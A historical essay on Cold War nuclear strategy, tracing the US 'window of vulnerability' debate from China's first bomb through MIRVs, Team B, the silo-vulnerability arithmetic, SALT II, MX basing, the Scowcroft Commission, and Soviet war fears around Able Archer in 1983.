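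China's later behaviour supported Robert Johnson's view more than Kennedy's. On the day of the test, its government promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the bomb did not lead to the attacks on neighbours that Kennedy had feared. In 1965 US Navy intelligence predicted that China would have submarine-launched missiles within a few years, but China did not test one from a submarine until the early 1980s. The fear of proliferation was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974, though Japan never built a bomb. Chinese caution does not prove that the bomb was harmless, because the American power that Johnson had expected to keep China cautious remained in place.

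### The Sino-Soviet crisis, 1969

In 1969 the Soviet Union considered, or pretended to consider, the attack on China's nuclear program that it had refused to discuss with Kennedy. On 2 March Chinese troops had ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that China meant to deter Soviet pressure and that its nuclear weapons had little to do with the decision.

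The CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike. The Soviet Union had about a thousand ICBMs. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear plants. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked a State Department analyst over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The analyst said the United States would be concerned and would want to stay out.

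American officials disagreed about what the question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that the chance of a Soviet strike was well below 50 percent. His department reasoned, much as Robert Johnson had in 1964, that a strike might miss some weapons, that China could rebuild, and that a long war might follow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, replied that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". A second collection of documents (Burr 2001) includes a memorandum by William Hyland of Kissinger's staff, who thought a limited Sino-Soviet war might solve the problem of China's bomb for the United States.

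Nixon's government chose neutrality because siding with either the Soviet Union or China would damage relations with the other. Kissinger wanted to lean towards China within that policy and advised Nixon to deplore reports of a Soviet strike. Gerson finds no support in the archives for a Chinese magazine's 2010 claim that Kissinger had threatened nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases.

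On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign communist governments how they would react to an attack on China. Chinese leaders had largely dismissed earlier Soviet threats, but now they ordered preparations for war, and in September they agreed to border talks. Gerson calls this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a country to negotiate. But the threats also nearly backfired, because China's leaders came to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert.

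It remains unknown whether Soviet leaders seriously planned a strike. Their air force in the Far East stood down in late August, which can be a sign of preparation. But asking so many foreigners about an attack made surprise less likely. It was better suited to frightening China into talks, which Moscow had been trying to arrange since March. China could also threaten a long ground war with its huge army, which worried Soviet leaders far more than its few missiles did.

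### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Harriman concluded in Moscow in July 1963, was the first major agreement to restrict the superpowers' nuclear weapons programmes. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The Soviet Union accepted the treaty while it was far behind in ICBMs. In mid-1963 it had 91 ICBM launchers and the United States had several hundred ICBMs, a larger gap in numbers than in 1961. The window had still narrowed in one respect, because 91 launchers were much harder to destroy in one blow than four. But this change was gradual, and the Soviet position on a test ban shifted quickly. In August 1962 the United States and Britain formally offered a ban that did not cover underground tests, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Eleven months later it accepted much the same terms. The Cuban crisis fell between the two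 dates, so fear of another such crisis explains the timing better than the change in the missile balance does.

Fear alone probably would not have produced the treaty. Earlier talks had stalled over inspections inside the Soviet Union, which this treaty did not need because other countries could detect most of the banned tests from outside. Both sides could also keep improving their weapons through underground tests, so neither had to give up much of an advantage or trust the other not to exploit one.

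Kennedy also wanted a test ban treaty to stop or delay the Chinese bomb, and he told the National Security Council in January 1963 that this was its main purpose. In June he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere in 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty and continued its own tests underground.

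## 1969–1979: How the window of vulnerability was calculated

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in the number of ICBMs, and attention shifted to what each missile could do. During the 1970s a group of American strategists calculated that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy nearly all the American ones in their silos. They expected a window of vulnerability to open in the early 1980s. Soviet records that became available after the Cold War show that the Soviet missiles were much less accurate than US intelligence had believed.

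### The American lead in MIRVs

The United States developed MIRVs first. It began flight tests in 1968 and deployed its first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 1970. The Soviet Union did not deploy a MIRVed missile until 1974. US officials could expect to lose their lead because Soviet engineers were capable of developing the same technology.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, when a ban could still have stopped both countries' MIRV programmes. In 1970 American negotiators offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but only with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow refused. Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing. That would have let Soviet engineers learn what the Americans already knew, and the United States had no way to check what Soviet factories were making. Neither government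 tried hard to find terms the other could accept. The agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers but not MIRVs.

American officials wanted to keep their lead in MIRVs because more warheads would help American missiles get past Soviet missile defences and make up for the larger number of Soviet missiles. But they took little account of what would happen once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. In 1974 Henry Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about that in 1969 and 1970.

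It is uncertain whether a ban would have held the Soviet Union back. John Hines, a former American defence analyst, interviewed about twenty Soviet officers, weapons designers and officials in the early 1990s. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) concludes that Soviet designers usually followed American technical advances, including MIRVs, but that pressure from Soviet arms factories drove the number of weapons. If he is right, a ban might have kept MIRVs off Soviet missiles for some years, but American restraint in building missiles would have made little difference.

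The American lead became a liability because Soviet missiles were larger. A missile's throw-weight is the weight it can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the small vehicle that aims and releases them. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads. The Soviet SS-17 carried four, the SS-19 six, and the SS-18 eight and later ten. According to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, by the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads and had finished deploying its MIRVed missiles, while the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year; by 1979 the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 on almost 500 missiles.

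### Counting what would be left

Paul Nitze, who had worked on NSC 68 and the Gaither Report, set out the danger in Foreign Affairs in January 1976. He counted the weapons each side would have left after one had attacked the other's forces, whereas most comparisons counted what each side had before a war. He measured what would be left, the "residual potential", in throw-weight, which favoured the side with the larger missiles.

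Lambeth (1975) similarly argued in a RAND paper, *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, that the Soviet Union seemed close to being able to disarm the Minuteman force while keeping a large reserve to coerce the United States during the war. He thought the Soviet Union might eventually have as many as 7,800 warheads.

Podvig quotes a common calculation from the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. Those 210 missiles, with ten warheads each, would carry 2,100 warheads, or about two for each of the roughly 1,000 American silos. The attack would leave the Soviet Union with 1,190 ICBMs and the United States with about 100.

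The United States would still have its bombers and submarines. But bombers would take hours to arrive, and submarine missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy silos. The president could order an attack on Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then use its remaining missiles on American cities. Nitze and his allies feared that the president would do nothing, and Nitze called his next article "Deterring Our Deterrent". Soviet leaders who expected the president to do nothing might not need to attack at all, because the Americans would see the danger too and give way in a crisis.

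American intelligence agencies used residual potential in their estimates from about 1976 until 1981. In their 1978 estimate, they projected the results by 1988 if each side attacked the other's silos with two warheads per silo. About 670 of 1,250 Soviet missiles would survive, but no more than about 17 of 1,000 American ones.

The window was expected to open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union would have accurate enough missiles, and to close in the second half of the decade, when the United States planned to deploy new missiles such as the MX. Kissinger endorsed the idea and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, estimated that the period of danger would last five to seven years.

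### Team B

In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, allowed a panel of outsiders to study the agencies' secret evidence and write a rival estimate. Critics had complained that the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) were too complacent about the Soviet Union. The critics had some grounds, since the agencies had underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would build in the late 1960s.

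Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, known as Team B. Its members included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior official under Ronald Reagan. Hines notes that the organisers deliberately chose people known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The exercise could therefore show whether the agencies had been too optimistic, but probably not whether they had been too pessimistic.

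Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war "could be fought and won" and that they wanted as much nuclear superiority as they could get. The panel saw the Soviet arsenal as a means of coercion as well as deterrence. It also argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies thought.

The agencies at first contested these findings, then moved towards them. In their next main estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, they wrote that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Team B was one source of this view, but in December 1976 the intelligence branches of the armed services already believed that the Soviet Union thought it could acquire the means to survive a nuclear war and dominate the peace that followed. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet aims in those terms.

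Nitze, Pipes and others took the argument to the public through the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group founded in 1976 that later opposed the SALT II treaty. Like the Gaither panel, Team B had judged Soviet intentions as well as weapons. Its claim about the accuracy of Soviet missiles was easier to test than its judgment of intentions.

### The silo arithmetic

Suppose that warheads scatter around a silo equally in all directions, with small misses more common than large ones. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then:

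1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Here R is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo. If R equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the silo is one half, because half of the warheads land within the CEP. If R is twice the CEP, the chance rises to fifteen in sixteen.

R depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo, and this example uses 300 metres. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead destroys the silo about 63 per cent of the time. Two independent warheads both fail about 14 per cent of the time (0.37 × 0.37), so at least one succeeds about 86 per cent of the time. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chance of destroying the silo is 32 per cent with one warhead and 54 per cent with two. An attack on 1,000 silos with two warheads each would therefore leave about 140 intact at a CEP of 250 metres and about 460 at 400 metres.

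Accuracy matters much more than explosive power. A warhead's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so halving the CEP helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A modest overestimate of Soviet accuracy could therefore make American silos look far more vulnerable than they were.

The calculation so far assumes that every warhead arrives, but some missiles fail to launch or break down in flight. The table shows what happens if R is still 300 metres and each warhead has an 85 per cent chance of arriving, the figure Podvig uses.

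| CEP | Two warheads that always arrive | Two warheads, each 85% reliable | Silos left out of 1,000, at 85% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 92% | 85% | 148 |
| 250 m | 86% | 79% | 215 |
| 280 m | 80% | 72% | 285 |
| 350 m | 64% | 56% | 437 |
| 400 m | 54% | 47% | 526 |
| 430 m | 49% | 43% | 572 |

US intelligence estimated the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres. A CEP of 250 metres gives a result of 79 per cent, within the 75 to 80 per cent range that the agencies reported in 1981.

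The table's figures also depend on the two warheads failing independently. If both came from the same missile, a single breakdown could lose both, and the success rate at 250 metres would be 73 per cent instead of 79. Soviet planners could avoid this by aiming warheads from two different missiles at each silo, but they still could not rule out an error common to the whole force. Soviet missiles would have had to fly over the Arctic, a route on which nobody had tested them, and a small error in estimating gravity along the way could have shifted every warhead in the same direction.

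Warheads could also interfere with each other, a problem that strategists called fratricide. The blast, radiation, dust and debris from the first explosion might destroy the second warhead or push it off course. If the second warhead never got through, the attack would destroy no more silos than if it had used one warhead per silo. The attacker could wait for the debris to settle, but the delay would give the Americans time to fire their surviving missiles.

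The United States might also have launched its missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them, an option called launch under attack. American satellites and radar would probably have detected Soviet ICBMs during their half-hour flight. If the president had then ordered a launch, many Soviet warheads would have hit empty silos. Relying on this option would have been dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war, but Soviet leaders could not have been sure that a president would refuse to use it.

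### What the Soviet records show

Podvig's main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official who worked on the defence industry. They contain copies of official documents and notes made at the time about missile tests, silos and production plans.

In 1974 US intelligence estimated that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres. It expected a new generation, due in the early 1980s, to achieve 280 metres. On those figures, the Soviet Union probably could not threaten most American silos until the mid-to-late 1980s. After Team B's review, the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres for the existing missiles. This small change made the estimate less accurate, since Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres.

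American analysts made a larger mistake when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in October 1977. They apparently took these for the new generation, arriving years early, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet figure was 350 to 430 metres. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and did not deploy them until 1988. American analysts partly corrected the mistake in 1985, when they raised their estimate for the SS-19 from about 220 to about 390 metres.

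| | US estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first MIRVed missiles | 470 m in 1974, about 400 m after 1976 | 650–700 m |
| CEP of the improved missiles | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Strength of the hardest silos | at least 5,000 psi | 1,500 psi |
| Soviet ICBMs able to survive a US first strike | about 650 (1978 estimate) | about 300 (1979) |
| ICBM warheads in 1988 | about 10,000 (forecast of 1981–82) | 6,200–6,500 (planned) |

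The strength of Soviet silos greatly affected Nitze's measure, which compared what both sides would have left, but it did not affect whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones. In 1979 only about a quarter of Soviet silos could withstand a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), and 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150 psi. American analysts overestimated both how many American missiles the Soviet Union could destroy and how many Soviet missiles would survive.

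The warhead forecasts were less consistently wrong. In 1974 the agencies projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Podvig's figures for the Soviet force in 1985 add up to about 6,450, so the low projection was close. The forecast of 10,000 assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore the limits in SALT II. The treaty may have made some difference, since Soviet designers had considered putting as many as 38 warheads on the SS-18. But Podvig suspects they dropped the idea because it was impractical.

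Podvig put the Soviet figures into a simple model of an attack that aimed two warheads at each Minuteman silo. He assumed that a silo would fail at 1,500 psi, that missiles were 85 per cent reliable and that there was no fratricide. When he used the American estimates of accuracy and yield instead, the results matched the NIEs, which suggests that the gap came from the data rather than his method. With the Soviet figures, the force in 1991 barely had the capability that US intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

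Podvig notes that the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while Soviet missiles would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 to reach American silos. He did not have the data to adjust for this. Errors usually grow with distance, so the real CEP was probably larger and the threat smaller. Leaving out fratricide also made the attack look more effective than it would have been. But Podvig acknowledges that simple models tend to understate what an attacker can do.

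He concludes that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman missiles, which goes further than his own results. The force of 1991 could have destroyed about three-quarters of them if it matched the American estimate for 1981. Even at 350 metres, the formula above gives slightly more than half. But there is strong evidence that Soviet missiles could not have destroyed close to 90 per cent of the American force in the early 1980s.

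Nitze's argument assumed that an attack would leave the United States almost unable to strike Soviet silos, so it depended on the attack destroying 90 per cent of American ICBMs rather than half. If half survived, they would carry about 1,100 warheads.

### Two objections

In the 1970s, some critics of the window of vulnerability doubted that the Soviet Union had the capability to destroy American ICBMs, or that its leaders could be confident of it, because so much could go wrong in an attack nobody had ever tried. Others argued that the capability would be useless even if it existed, because American submarines and bombers would survive. A 1980 NIE judged that those forces could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value without ICBMs.

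The Kataev papers support the doubts about Soviet capability, but they have no bearing on whether American submarines and bombers were enough to deter an attack, because that depended on how leaders would behave. Nitze's side could accept that every American submarine would survive and still argue that no president would use them against Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets would then strike American cities.

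The weak point in this reply is that Soviet leaders would have had to explode some 2,000 warheads on American soil, with heavy fallout, and trust the president not to retaliate. If they were wrong, they would lose their country. Restraint might have been rational for the president, but no Soviet government could have counted on it. The claim that the Soviet Union could profit from the window without attacking is harder to test, because a government that believes it is in danger can give way in a crisis even if the danger does not exist.

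Arms Control Wonk's *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008) accepts Podvig's conclusion and compares the episode to a British invasion scare of the 1840s. Lord Palmerston warned in 1845 that steamships had turned the Channel into a river that an army could cross by "a steam bridge". Panic spread after a letter from the Duke of Wellington about the undefended coast reached the press, although Britain had a much better fleet than France. People worried about the coast and overlooked the fleet that made up for its weakness, much as the later alarm left out the submarines.

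### What Soviet officers said

Podvig argues that the Soviet missile programme was designed for retaliation. The Soviet Union spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles, early warning, and electronics that could withstand radiation. This spending suggests a focus on retaliation but doesn't prove it, because a country planning to strike first would also want a protected reserve. In 1980 the Soviet Union also shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. This is better evidence, because a government intent on destroying silos would probably have wanted that accuracy.

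Hines's interviews give a more mixed picture. His most forthcoming witness was General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on strategy in the Soviet General Staff for 26 years. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 per cent of Soviet industry. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he repeatedly asked his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether it was only an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never discussed launching a first strike.

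Danilevich also said that military planners altered their later models to make nuclear war look less terrible, and that until the early 1980s they believed the Soviet Union could survive one. They thought they could win by striking at the United States and then using their advantages in missiles and silos. But in 1968 Iurii Mozzhorin, the director of the leading Soviet missile research institute, had told Grechko that his institute's calculations showed the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

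Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines in an interview for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that the basic Soviet posture was preemption, because well-informed officials did not trust their missiles and communications to work after an American attack. Another expert had calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack, though the missile forces' own institute put the figure at 10 per cent.

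Others disagreed about preemption. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues in 1991 that it had not been technically possible until very recently, and that leaders would have taken too long to decide on it. General Gelii Batenin said that in a European war the Soviet Union would have tried to strike NATO's nuclear weapons first if it saw NATO preparing to use them. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports other testimony that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin forbade officials even to discuss preemption.

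Even if Surikov was right, he was describing preemption out of weakness, whereas Nitze's window depended on Soviet leaders feeling strong enough to attack deliberately or to threaten an attack for political gain.

The interviews conflict more directly with Podvig's account on whether the Soviet Union sought superiority. Podvig sees no effort to go beyond rough equality with the United States, but Danilevich and Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, told Hines that the Soviet Union did seek superiority, so Team B was right about that. Hines thinks that Soviet leaders wanted superiority for security, because they thought equality would not last, and that most of them did not expect superiority to bring victory in a nuclear war.

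Hines and Podvig agree that the arms industry played a large part in the build-up. In 1969, for example, Soviet leaders met near Yalta to choose between the SS-17 and SS-19 missiles. They built both, a costly compromise that satisfied both design bureaus. Hines thinks American analysts read too much strategy into such decisions because they assumed the Soviet armed forces ordered the weapons they needed. Burr and Savranskaya note that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded.

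Soviet tests in the mid-1960s may also challenge Podvig's calculation. According to Tsygichko, the tests used conventional explosives to imitate nuclear explosions at ground level, and showed that a blast as far as a kilometre away could disable a silo by jamming its door or damaging the missile. American analysts counted a silo as destroyed only if the damage was permanent. If Soviet planners counted any disabled silo, they may have thought their missiles more effective than Podvig's model suggests. With a lethal radius of 500 metres, two reliable warheads with a CEP of 400 metres would disable a silo about 89 per cent of the time.

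But the tests used early Soviet silos, which were much weaker than Minuteman silos. Danilevich said that Soviet planners had stopped relying on ground-level explosions by the late 1970s. Dmitrii Ustinov, the defence minister of the early 1980s, did ask a military institute to study a low-flying missile attack on American silos. The institute found that such an attack would be too inaccurate and unreliable, and advised against planning for one. Ustinov's request shows that Soviet leaders had at least some interest in the idea, although their own experts did not believe the window existed.

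The witnesses were recalling events from ten to thirty years earlier, and some had reputations to defend. Hines could not check their accounts against Soviet military archives, which remained closed for the period after 1963. Hines also interviewed Kataev, so the interviews and the documents Podvig used are not wholly independent.

Almost all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Part of their evidence was Soviet satellite photographs of American silos, which seemed poorly protected and too close together to survive an attack. The General Staff concluded that the United States intended to launch its missiles before it was attacked, and for the next two decades Soviet officials routinely called American ICBMs first-strike weapons.

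## 1979–1983: Arms control, new missiles and Soviet fear of attack

Belief in the window of vulnerability affected American policy well before anyone could check it against Soviet records. Opponents of arms control cited it in arguing against the SALT II treaty, and two presidents looked for a way to protect the new MX missile from a Soviet first strike. In 1983 a presidential commission concluded that the danger to American silos did not need an urgent remedy. By then Soviet leaders were worrying about a window of vulnerability on their own side.

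### The fight over SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The treaty set equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers, allowed each side 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, and limited the Soviet SS-18 to ten warheads. It would expire at the end of 1985. Carter needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify it.

Paul Nitze, the treaty's best-informed opponent, objected that it would expire just when the balance was worst for the United States, and that it let the Soviet Union keep some 300 very large missiles. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a Nitze biography, describes a letter he sent to Senators Frank Church and Jacob Javits in September 1979. He told them that a Soviet first strike, using only about 35 per cent of Soviet ICBM warheads, would destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs, 35 per cent of submarine missiles and half the bombers.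 Members of Congress could not check these figures because they could not see the secret war plans.

Nitze also feared that the treaty would make Congress complacent about paying for new weapons. According to the State Department, Carter's administration replied that the United States would need all its planned defence increases even with the treaty, and many more without it.

After a month of hearings in the summer of 1979, Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* judged that the treaty's prospects had improved, but that ratification would almost certainly require an American arms build-up. In September the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba set the treaty back. In October it gained the support of Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, according to *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979). But the Senate debate slipped into 1980,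 partly because the Senate was busy with a tax bill. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* reported that opponents had leaked a hostile draft report and claimed that 11 of the 17 members of the Armed Services Committee would endorse it.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. He had hoped for a vote in early spring, but arms control specialists interviewed for *Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980) now doubted that the Senate would ever ratify the treaty.

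It is unclear whether the Senate would have approved SALT II without the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. General Edward Rowny, who campaigned against the treaty, recalled that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water for several months". Oyos (1996), in *Jimmy Carter and SALT II*, thinks the vote was too close to call. Carter (1979), in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, acknowledged that nineteen senators were still discussing their doubts with him in mid-December, including doubts about the military balance. Their votes were enough to decide the outcome either way.

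The invasion therefore ended the treaty's chances, but the window argument had helped to put them in doubt. It is hard to say how many votes that argument changed, because critics also attacked Soviet conduct in the Third World and the treaty's verification provisions, and Carter was unpopular. Both governments kept to the unratified treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

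### Where to put the MX

The MX was an ICBM that weighed nearly 100 tons and carried ten accurate warheads. In an ordinary silo it would be as vulnerable as a Minuteman and a more tempting target, since two Soviet warheads might destroy ten American ones.

In 1976 Nitze had proposed building many cheap shelters and moving missiles among them at random. Carter adopted a version of this in 1979, with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. An attacker who did not know which shelters held missiles would have to hit them all, which would take 9,200 warheads at two per shelter.

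The plan worked only if the Soviet Union did not build too many warheads. Colin Gray's 1981 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a forecast of 8,600 Soviet ICBM warheads by late 1985 under SALT II, slightly too few for such an attack. Without treaty limits, former defense secretary Harold Brown projected 14,000 to 17,000 by 1990, enough to hit every shelter twice with thousands left over. Gray doubted that Soviet industry could build so many. But if Brown was right, opponents of SALT II were opposing the limits that would have protected the MX.

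The shelters also needed a great deal of land, and many people in Nevada and Utah opposed them. President Ronald Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. The next year he proposed putting 100 missiles in 100 very strong silos built close together, almost the opposite of the earlier plan. In theory, the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy or deflect the ones behind them. Nobody knew whether this would work, and Congress withheld the money to produce the missile.

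In January 1983 Reagan appointed the President's Commission on Strategic Forces under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser. The commission's report (1983) compared the five-year costs of several options.

| Option | Cost, 1984–88 (billions of 1982 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 100 MX in closely spaced silos | 22.9 |
| 100 MX among 300 closely spaced shelters | 22.9, with large later costs |
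| The same, with a missile defence system | 27.9, with large later costs |
| 100 MX in existing Minuteman silos | 14.6 |
| Development of a small single-warhead missile | 5.3, with large later costs |

The commission recommended the last two, at a total cost of $19.9 billion. Reagan agreed in April, but Congress later limited the MX force. The plan shrank from 200 missiles in a survivable system to 50 in existing, vulnerable silos (Zwart, 2012). The small missile never entered service.

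### How the Scowcroft Commission set the window aside

Several people who worked on the report had earlier taken the window seriously, including Henry Kissinger, a senior counsellor to the commission. James Woolsey, a member, had defended Nitze when Carter's advisers criticised his calculations in 1976.

The commission still believed that Soviet missiles could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos, an estimate that Soviet records later showed to be much too high. But it argued that earlier studies were wrong to consider the silos in isolation, because a Soviet planner would also have to deal with American bombers and could not surprise both the silos and the bombers.

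The reason was that missiles from submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases much sooner than Soviet ICBMs could reach the silos. If Soviet commanders wanted all the warheads to land at the same time, they would have to launch the ICBMs first, and American bombers on alert would take off as soon as the launch was detected. If they launched all the missiles at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos. The president could use that time to fire the American ICBMs, knowing from the explosions that the attack was real.

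The Soviet Union could avoid this problem by attacking only the silos at first, with thousands of warheads. But then most of the alert bombers would escape, and the submarines at sea would survive in any case. The commission thought these forces, and the many things that could go wrong with such an attack, would deter it. It concluded that silo vulnerability was "not a sufficiently dominant part of the overall problem" to justify building new silos or missile defences immediately.

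The commission still supported building the MX, mainly for reasons other than protecting missiles. The United States had already spent over $5 billion on the MX, and the commission thought that cancelling it would suggest the country lacked resolve and give the Soviet Union less reason to negotiate. It also wanted the ability to destroy Soviet silos and command bunkers quickly, so that Soviet leaders could not expect to gain from a limited nuclear attack or a conventional war in Europe.

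*Notes and Comment* (1983), a column in The New Yorker, said the commission had been formed to solve the problem of the window of vulnerability and had "simply erased it", contradicting what Reagan had been saying for years. The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the findings "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more". The United States already had bombers and submarines in 1979, when the vulnerability of its silos was a main argument against SALT II. If they made vulnerable silos tolerable in 1983, they had done so then too. The commission also wrote that missiles should carry one warhead each so that no single target would be worth much, yet it proposed to put ten in each MX silo.

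Defenders of the report had a reasonable answer on the first point. *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pointed out that the bombers and ICBMs protected each other only while Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. The commission expected that protection to weaken by the end of the century and proposed the small missile, which could be mobile, as the long-term remedy. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) welcomed that part of the plan. This answer justifies the small missile much better than the MX, which would sit in the old silos in the meantime.

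### How the remedies looked from Moscow

The commission said that 100 MX missiles would not threaten stability, because their 1,000 warheads could not cover all of the nearly 1,400 Soviet ICBM launchers. Soviet planners had less reason to be reassured, because their 638 SS-18s and SS-19s carried most of the Soviet ICBM warheads, and 1,000 American warheads could hit each of those silos once, with more than 300 to spare. The Soviet Union also depended far more on ICBMs than the United States. Gray calculated that the 200 MX missiles originally planned would eventually threaten more than 70 per cent of the payload of Soviet strategic forces, whereas American ICBMs carried about 30 per cent of the American payload.

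Soviet leaders also had reason to fear for their own safety. Nitze's scenario had troubled Carter's staff, who looked for ways to fight a limited nuclear war so that a president would not have to choose between surrendering and attacking Soviet cities. In 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on attacking the Soviet political leadership. US officials saw this as a way to strengthen deterrence, but Soviet leaders could see it as a plan to destroy their government in a first strike.

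A new American missile, the Pershing II, increased that fear. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station it in West Germany, mainly in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* puts the Pershing II's flight time to Moscow at five to six minutes, which would have left Soviet leaders almost no time to confirm a warning, reach shelter or order retaliation. The US government said the missile's range was about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet officials did not believe this.

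In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began an operation called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Much of what Western governments learned about it came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. According to the State Department, he reported that Soviet leaders feared a "decapitating" strike by Pershing IIs and thought the United States could prepare a surprise attack in seven to ten days. Gordievsky did not believe an attack was coming, and his London office at first ignored Moscow's requests for evidence. When its officers saw that Moscow was serious, they sent reports that may have exaggerated the danger and that reinforced Moscow's fears.

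### Able Archer and the dispute over Soviet fear

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its staffs practised procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders responded by putting fighter-bombers in East Germany on alert, ordering each regiment to arm a squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were involved. American intelligence later learned that Soviet air units in Poland had also prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

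General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, knew only about the alert in East Germany when he advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. He wrote in 1989 that he was not sure he would have given the same advice if he had known everything. By his account, KGB analysts had predicted that a Western attack would begin from the same alert stage that NATO was simulating. A real American alert might therefore have seemed to confirm that an attack was coming.

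The intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a "genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that talk of war was mostly propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed in 1990, after reviewing hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It said that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2015).

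Other unusual precautions also suggest that the fear was real. In spring 1984, the Soviet army did not send its trucks to help with the harvest, apparently for the first time since the Second World War. The 1983 Able Archer exercise was also less routine than sceptics claim, since the National Security Archive (2013) found that it had at least four new features. Reagan wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us", according to National Security Archive documents.

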